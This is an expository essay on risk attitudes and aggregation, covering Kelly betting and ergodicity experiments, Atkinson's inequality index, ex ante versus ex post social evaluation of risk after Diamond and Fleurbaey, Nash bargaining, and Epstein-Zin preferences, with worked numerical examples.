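Experiments with repeated bets let people learn from their results. Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people 25 dollars each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. Most were students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms. The experimenters told them that the coin had a 60 per cent chance of landing heads, and every bet paid even money. Players kept what they had at the end, up to 250 dollars, but they learned about this limit only when a bet could take them to it.

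The Kelly stake is 20 per cent of the balance on heads every time. The players bet 15 per cent on average. Someone who always bet that share would have an exponent of about −0.34, so the average looks like that of people betting slightly more cautiously than Kelly.

The individual results were very different from that. Only 21 per cent of the players reached the limit, while 28 per cent lost practically everything. Eighteen players staked their whole balance on a single flip, and 41 bet on tails at least once. Many bet too little and then too much, and several raised their stakes after losing. The average bet doesn't show how much such swings slow growth. A player who always bets 15 per cent grows her money by about 1.9 per cent a flip in the long run, but one who alternates between betting nothing and 30 per cent grows hers by only about 0.7 per cent.

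The limit on winnings also makes the game a poor test of the exponent. In simulations by Haghani and Dewey, players who always bet between 10 and 20 per cent on heads had a 95 per cent chance of reaching 250 dollars. A player who staked everything each time would have only a 13 per cent chance, because they would have to win four flips in a row. Even someone who wanted only to maximise expected winnings should therefore have bet moderately. The experiment shows that financially educated people can badly mishandle a favourable bet, but it can't show whether they would have preferred the geometric mean if they had understood it.

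### Gambles that add and gambles that multiply

Other experiments test the growth theory described earlier, under which the exponent should be 1 for gambles that add or subtract fixed amounts and 0 for gambles that multiply wealth. In the original Copenhagen study, *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, 18 people made more than 600 choices each. They were more cautious in the session with multiplicative gambles, to about the level the theory predicts. Critics replied that the sessions also differed in how much wealth people could expect, how clearly they could see the outcomes and what limits applied to their wealth.

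Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022) report related experiments with stated choices in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*. People were more cautious with multiplicative gambles when they had to answer quickly, but not when they had time to think. The adjustment might therefore be intuitive.

Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, repeated the Copenhagen study with 58 participants and a plan registered in advance. Participants started with 1,000 points and learned what each of nine images did to their balance. For example, one image always added 309.5 points in the additive session, and one always multiplied the balance by 1.184 in the multiplicative session. Participants then made 160 choices in which each option was a fair coin toss between two images. Their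 balance stayed on the screen and changed with every choice, and their final points determined a payment averaging 500 Danish kroner (about 75 dollars).

The researchers compared a model in which each person has one exponent for both sessions with a model in which everyone has an exponent of 1 in the additive session and 0 in the multiplicative one. They had planned to stop once the Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than its rival, passed 10, and it did so in favour of the model with changing exponents. Ole Peters, who developed the theory, co-wrote the paper, but the researchers registered the analysis in advance, which gave them less room to favour his theory.

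Skjold and colleagues provide strong evidence that a single exponent, applied to the current balance, doesn't describe people's choices in both settings. It is less clear that people were trying to maximise growth. In the additive session, a participant who looked ahead to her final payment could pool the gambles, treating each as one small part of a sum. Her choices would then be close to those that maximise expected value, even if her exponent was 0 throughout. In the multiplicative session, every gamble scales the whole payment, so pooling wouldn't have this effect. One exponent applied to the final payment could therefore produce a similar shift in choices between the sessions.

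Neither explanation fits people who count everything they own. Suppose a participant has 100,000 kroner in savings and behaves like a Kelly bettor with the 500 kroner in the game. For small gambles, this implies an exponent of about −200 for her total wealth, which is absurd for the reason Rabin gave. She must be treating the game as separate from her savings. The experiments measure an exponent for points in a game, and using it for a pension would require asking the same person about her pension.

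### From how people choose to how they should choose

Even a careful estimate for one kind of decision may not apply to another. Alaoui and Penta point out that the same person can seem bold about one good and cautious about another, because the value she gets from each extra unit falls faster for some goods than for others. So an average from a financial survey is a poor guide to a decision about surgery.

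Choices also contain mistakes. Most of Haghani and Dewey's players bet on tails at least once when the coin was biased towards heads, but that is no reason to advise anyone else to do so. Haghani and Dewey later talked to the players about Kelly betting, and thought the players would do better if they played again. Discussion might also improve answers to the doubling question. Someone who says that she would risk only 7 per cent of her wealth should hear that her exponent is about −9, and that no prize would then persuade her to accept an even chance of losing 8 per cent. If she finds that unreasonable, she has grounds to revise her answer, and the revised answer is a better guide.

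For an adviser who manages a client's money, considered answers of this kind are probably the best evidence, since the client bears the losses. They are much weaker evidence for someone who makes decisions about other people's lives. Nearly all the estimates above concern money or consumption, so a linear utilitarian who thinks welfare is the logarithm of money can accept an exponent near 0 without changing her view. The same estimate would support taking the geometric mean of lives saved only if each further life saved matters less than the one before, or if caution about lives is justified for some other reason, and surveys about pay and spending don't test either claim.

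## Averaging over people as well as futures

A decision made for other people usually affects some of them more than others. A flood barrier protects some households better than their neighbours, by an amount that depends on the weather. A planner must average over both people and futures to reduce such a choice to one number, and the two averages can have different exponents. The exponent for people determines how readily a gain to one person makes up for a loss to another.

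### Atkinson's measure of inequality

Suppose Ann has 4 units and Bob has 1. Their average is 2.5, but a planner who uses the geometric mean over people thinks this distribution is only as good as 2 units each. Economists call this amount the equally distributed equivalent. It is the counterpart of a certainty equivalent, with people in place of futures. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) credits the idea to Serge Kolm and Anthony Atkinson.

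Atkinson's index of inequality is the shortfall from the average, as a share of the average. If h is the exponent for people, it is

A = 1 − Mₕ/M₁

For Ann and Bob, the index is 10 per cent at h = 0.5, 20 per cent at 0, 36 per cent at −1 and 60 per cent for the minimum. An index of 20 per cent means the planner would give up a fifth of the total to have the rest divided equally. The calculation is the same for one person with an even chance of 4 or 1. If her exponent were 0, she would give up a fifth of the expected amount to avoid the risk. But the exponents for people and for futures describe different attitudes, since someone can take risks with her own money and still care a great deal about the poor.

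### When the order of averaging matters

With one shared exponent, a planner can average over people or over futures first. Let xᵢₛ be what person i gets in future s, which has probability πₛ, and let there be n people. The mean over people in future s is the p-th root of the average of xᵢₛᵖ. To average these means over futures, the planner raises each one to the power p, which cancels the root. The result is

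(Σₛ πₛ Σᵢ xᵢₛᵖ/n)^(1/p)

and averaging over futures first gives the same double sum. At p = 0 the logarithms add up in either order, and the minimum is the smallest number in the whole table either way.

When the two exponents differ, the root and the power no longer cancel, so the order of averaging can matter. Suppose a fair coin decides which of Ann and Bob gets 4 and which gets 1. Each expects 2.5, so the geometric mean of their expected amounts is 2.5. If we instead take the geometric mean over people first, it is 2 however the coin lands, so its expectation is also 2.

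| Exponent for futures | Exponent for people | Futures averaged first | People averaged first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | −∞ | 2.5 | 1 |

In general, by a version of Minkowski's inequality, applying the higher exponent first never gives the lower result.

Averaging over futures first, which economists call the ex ante approach, reflects a concern for fair prospects. Ann and Bob have the same chances, so the planner sees no inequality between them. Averaging over people first, the ex post approach, reflects a concern for fair results. The planner then does see inequality, because one of them is certain to end up with four times as much as the other. The next table applies both orders to four options, using the geometric mean over people and the expectation over futures. It also shows the arithmetic mean and the geometric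 mean, each applied over both people and futures.

| Option | Plain average | Prospects rule (futures first) | Results rule (people first) | Geometric throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin decides who gets 4 and who gets 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Ann gets 4 and Bob gets 1 for certain | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both get 4 on heads and 1 on tails | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Both get 2.2 for certain | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

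### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

The best-known argument for fair prospects comes from Peter Diamond's reply to Harsanyi, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond 1967). In Fleurbaey's version, a planner can either give Ann a prize worth 4 and Bob nothing, or toss a coin to decide who gets the prize. Harsanyi's sum of expected utilities is the same either way. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

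Mongin traces a line of criticism of utilitarianism's distributive consequences back to Diamond, and thinks it has little to do with Harsanyi's theorem itself. But the example does bear on one of the theorem's premises. If giving the prize to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Bob, the independence axiom implies that a lottery between the two can't be better than either. Anyone who agrees with Diamond must therefore reject independence for the overall ranking. The results rule doesn't match his intuition either, since it gives the coin toss and the outright gift to Ann the same value in the table.

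Fleurbaey reports a reply by the philosopher John Broome. If a fair chance matters, then losing after a fair lottery is a better outcome for Bob than losing without one, and his utility should include the difference. For example, if having had a chance raises the loser's amount from 1 to 1.2, the results rule values the toss at about 2.19 and the outright gift at 2. This preserves the axiom, but the planner then has to decide how much a fair chance is worth, because the choice of exponent doesn't determine it.

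### The case for judging results

Fleurbaey thinks the prospects rule has a worse fault. He imagines a change in the climate that will either help the high latitudes and harm the low ones or do the reverse. In both cases the final distribution is much worse than before. But if nobody's expected utility falls, the change counts as harmless under the prospects rule, even though it will count as a catastrophe under the same rule once the outcome is known.

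The table includes a small example of this. Under the prospects rule, the planner prefers a coin toss that gives one person 4 and the other 1 to giving each person 2.2 for certain. Once the coin lands, she ranks the result below 2.2 each, whoever won. Fleurbaey compares her to someone with an omniscient adviser who shares her values. She should follow the adviser's recommendation if she could hear it, and here she can work it out without knowing how the coin will land.

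The results rule avoids this, but it overrules Ann and Bob, who both prefer the coin toss to 2.2 because it gives each of them an expected 2.5. A planner who refuses the toss violates the Pareto principle applied to expected amounts, which says that an option with a higher expected amount for everyone is better overall. Fleurbaey replies that Ann and Bob agree only because they don't know which of them will get 1, and that person would prefer 2.2 if they knew. This reply seems more convincing when a planner imposes the risk on people than when they understand it and ask for it.

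The results rule does respect unanimity when everyone shares the same fate. If both people get 4 on heads and 1 on tails, no inequality can arise, and the rule ranks the gamble above a certain 2.2 each, as they do. Using the geometric mean over both people and futures ranks the gamble below 2.2 each, so it is more cautious than everyone affected, like the earlier planner. Fleurbaey objects to this extra caution because he measures amounts on a scale where expected value correctly shows how good a prospect is for one person.

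Fleurbaey turns these points into a theorem with three conditions. First, a prospect must be better if its result is better in every future. Second, if everyone is equal in every future under both prospects, the one with the higher expected amount must be better. Third, when nothing is uncertain, an option that is better for everyone must be better overall. We can replace the distribution in each future with its equally distributed equivalent, and by the first condition this changes the prospect's value by as little as we like. Everyone then faces the same risk, so by the second condition the planner must rank prospects by the expectation of the equally distributed equivalent, which is the results rule. The theorem doesn't set the exponent for people, which can even be 1.

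Some people object that the planner should avoid risks that everyone shares, because bad luck would then be a catastrophe for everyone. Fleurbaey thinks this objection is attractive only when the catastrophe also threatens later generations, and his population already includes them. His rule therefore keeps an exponent of 1 for futures, so anyone unwilling to gamble with extinction when outcomes are measured by total welfare will find the same difficulty here.

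### Risks that only some people take

The results rule can undervalue a gamble that affects only one person. Suppose Ann can toss a coin for 4 on heads or 1 on tails, while Bob has 2 for certain. The geometric mean over people is 2.83 on heads and 1.41 on tails, which averages 2.12. Giving Ann 2.25 for certain would produce the same figure, so the planner values her gamble at 2.25, although it is worth 2.5 to her and doesn't affect Bob. As the number of unaffected people grows, the planner's value for Ann's gamble falls towards 2.

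With the harmonic mean over people, Bob's amount matters too. The planner values Ann's gamble at 2 if Bob has 2, but at 2.4 if he has 20. If Ann's alternative is a certain 2.2, she should gamble only if Bob has 20. Fleurbaey points out that the people who most clearly face no risk are the dead, so the welfare of past generations could affect decisions about future ones. Leaving them out makes the evaluation depend on when it takes place, which he considers a deep failure of rationality.

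The geometric mean partly avoids this problem. Bob's amount multiplies the value of both of Ann's options equally, so its size can't change which is better. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) shows that rules of Fleurbaey's kind can ignore the utilities of the dead only if they are utilitarian or have a special multiplicative form. The multiplicative form allows any degree of inequality aversion only if individual utilities stay within certain limits.

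Fleurbaey also proves a stronger result about groups whose members share exactly the same risk while everyone else faces none. If the planner must follow such a group's unanimous preference and also satisfy his condition on results, the only rule left is a weighted sum of expected amounts, with no aversion to inequality. He takes this more seriously than the ordinary Pareto objection, because nobody in the group can lose from the agreement while others in it gain. *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber 2022) describes another conflict between rationality and respect for individual preferences, which arises even in evaluating one person's well-being.

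One partial remedy weights people by rank instead of using a power mean. Suppose the worse-off of two people gets two thirds of the weight. If Bob has 20, Ann is poorer than him whether she wins or loses, so the planner values her gamble at its expected amount, 2.5. If he has 2, winning would make her richer than him, and the planner values the gamble at only 2. In general, these rules depend only on everyone's expected amounts as long as nobody's rank depends on the future.

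### Saving for a later generation

The order of averaging can also change how much people should save. Adler and Treich (2016), in *Consumption, Risk and Prioritarianism*, study planners who give extra weight to the worse-off. Under standard assumptions, planners who apply that weight to each person's expected well-being always choose more consumption today than a utilitarian would, while those who apply it to each person's well-being in each possible outcome usually choose less.

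Suppose one generation has 14 units to divide between itself and the next, which will also receive either 0 or 6 units at equal odds. If welfare is the logarithm of consumption, a utilitarian consumes 8 units and leaves 6. The next generation then gets either 6 or 12, which is worth about as much to it as a certain 8.5. A planner who compares the generations by the value of their prospects therefore considers the next one better off. If she takes the harmonic mean of the two values, she raises present consumption to about 8.1. A planner who uses the harmonic mean over both people and futures gives more weight to the future in which the next generation has little, and chooses about 7.8.

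The differences here are small but have opposite signs, so saying that a policy should give priority to the worse-off doesn't settle whether it should do more for an uncertain future.

### The geometric mean of expected utilities

Nash bargaining, which Garrabrant includes in geometric rationality, uses the prospects rule. It takes each person's expected utility, measured from an agreed zero, and then the geometric mean over people. This can favour tossing a coin over every certain outcome. If Ann gets the prize with probability t, and the winner has 4 and the loser 1, the product of their expected amounts is

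(1 + 3t)(4 − 3t)

This is 4 if either gets the prize for certain, and it peaks at 6.25 when t is one half. The sum of expected amounts is 5 whatever t is, so a utilitarian has no reason to toss a coin.

*unpacking geometric rationality* traces the preference for randomising to the fact that the rule multiplies sums of utilities. Multiplying out the expected amounts at t = ½ gives the average of 4 × 4, 4 × 1, 1 × 4 and 1 × 1. The largest term, 4 × 4, requires Ann and Bob both to win, which happens in no future. In each possible future, the product is 4. Someone who cares only about how people end up should find this hard to accept, though someone who cares about fair chances won't mind it.

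The best lottery also doesn't depend on anyone's unit of utility. That is useful when a planner can't compare how much things matter to different people, but it is a drawback when she can. Suppose one dose of a drug would give Ann ten more years of life or Bob one more year, and each person's gain is measured from zero extra years. If Ann gets the dose with probability t, the product of their expected gains is 10t(1 − t). This is largest when t is 1/2, so the rule gives each of them an even chance. The expected total gain is then 5.5 years, compared with ten years if Ann were certain to get the dose.

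The rule breaks the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of independence. Suppose a council can build a hospital that gives the north of a town 4 and the south 1, or a bridge that gives the north 1 and the south 5. The geometric means are 2 and 2.24, so the council prefers the bridge. Now suppose there is an even chance of a railway grant, which would replace either project and give the north 1 and the south 9. If the council plans to build the hospital if the grant fails, the expected amounts are 2.5 for the north and 5 for the south, with a geometric mean of 3.54. If it plans to build the bridge instead, they are 1 and 7, with a geometric mean of 2.65. The council now prefers the hospital, because the chance of the railway already gives the south good prospects.

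If the grant then fails, a council that recalculates from scratch will switch to the bridge, against its own plan. Such switches can leave everyone with worse prospects. Suppose a planner chooses the coin toss for 4 or 1, and after it lands she is offered 2.1 for each person instead. She accepts whichever way it landed, because 2.1 is more than the geometric mean of 4 and 1. Ann and Bob each had an expected 2.5 before the toss, but they now get 2.1 for certain, which the planner would have rejected at the start. Judging prospects therefore respects unanimity in a single choice but may violate it over a series of choices.

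A similar complaint is that the planner would never hand over the prize, because tossing another coin would make the chances equal again. Fleurbaey reports a reply by Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal, who let the planner calculate expected utilities at one relevant time and stick to the result. A council that does this is consistent and builds the hospital after the grant fails. But a neighbouring council with the same two projects, which never had any prospect of a railway, should build the bridge. Residents of the south may reasonably object to losing the bridge because of a railway they never got.

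Much of the conflict disappears if people can agree in advance to share. If Ann and Bob agree that the winner will hand over 1.5, both have 2.5 for certain. Of the four options in the table, this one has the highest value under every rule shown. The hard cases involve things that people can't divide or compensate one another for, such as an organ for transplant.

### One function for Harsanyi and Rawls

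Gonzalez and Huynh argue for using the same function over people and over futures. In their 2026 paper, a planner first reduces each person's outcomes across futures to one number, then chooses by comparing those numbers across people. Their central axiom, Aggregation Consistency, requires that if the planner would choose the same options in every future, she must also choose them before she knows which future will happen. In their example, if climate adaptation is the best policy under both high and low warming, it should still be best when the amount of warming is unknown.

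The prospects rule fails this test because it chooses the toss beforehand but chooses 2.2 each after either result of the coin. Gonzalez and Huynh prove that, under standard conditions on averages and on collective choice, the function for people must match the function for futures. A planner who uses the geometric mean over people must therefore use it over futures too. Harsanyi's utilitarian position uses an exponent of 1 for both. Gonzalez and Huynh present Rawls's position as a parallel case, with the minimum for both.

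The minimum doesn't quite meet their conditions as written. If one option gives two people 1 and 5 and another gives them 1 and 3, the unanimity condition allows only the first, but the minimum ranks the two equally. A weaker condition, which rules out only options that are worse for everyone, would probably fix this. Rawls would have resisted the parallel between people and futures, since he kept fairness between people apart from the maximin rule for uncertain choices.

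The result is a good reason not to average over futures first with two different exponents, but a weaker reason to use the same exponent for people and futures, because the framework assumes that the planner averages over futures first. Fleurbaey's planner averages over people first, so she can use an exponent of 0 for people and 1 for futures and still choose consistently in the coin case. Gonzalez and Huynh also apply one procedure to everyone's risks, whatever each person's attitude to risk. For someone who judges her own prospects by expected value, a shared exponent of 0 brings back the excessive caution that Fleurbaey objected to.

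### Risk and time

One person's life raises the same issue, with years in place of people. The usual power utility has one exponent for both risk and time. Epstein and Zin (1989), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*, separate the two. Epstein, in *Risk aversion and asset prices*, uses a formula of the same kind. In a version with weights that sum to 1, the value of a plan from year t onwards is

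Vₜ = [(1 − β)cₜ^ρ + βK^ρ]^(1/ρ), where K = (E[Vₜ₊₁ᵖ])^(1/p)

Here c is consumption and β is the weight on the future. The person first uses the exponent p to turn next year's uncertain value into a certainty equivalent, K. She then combines K with this year's consumption using ρ, which sets how willing she is to move consumption between years. Her elasticity of substitution over time is 1/(1 − ρ). The exponent p can differ from ρ.

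The order of averaging depends on when she learns the result. Suppose she will consume 2 this year, and a coin toss decides whether she consumes 4 or 1 next year. She weights the two years equally and uses an exponent of 1 for risk and 0 for time. If she learns the result next year, she takes the geometric mean of 2 and the expected 2.5, so the plan is worth 2.24. If she learns it now, the two years are worth either 2.83 or 1.41, which averages 2.12. She prefers to learn later, even though learning now would not change what she consumes. Swapping the exponents makes her prefer to learn now.

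Epstein and Zin themselves warned, in a passage quoted by Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) in *Time Consistency Temporal Resolution and Separation*, that attitudes to timing seem intertwined with both substitution and risk aversion. *Disentangling Risk Aversion and Intertemporal Substitution Through a Reference Level* adds that one cannot interpret 1 − p as a measure of risk aversion without knowing the elasticity. In the example, p is 1, but if the coin lands now, next year's gamble is worth the same to her as a certain 2.25 instead of 2.5.

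Kubler and colleagues also discuss an alternative that fully separates risk from time and makes people indifferent to when they learn a result. But under this alternative, choices aren't always consistent over time, so a person may later want to abandon her plan, as the council did when its grant failed.
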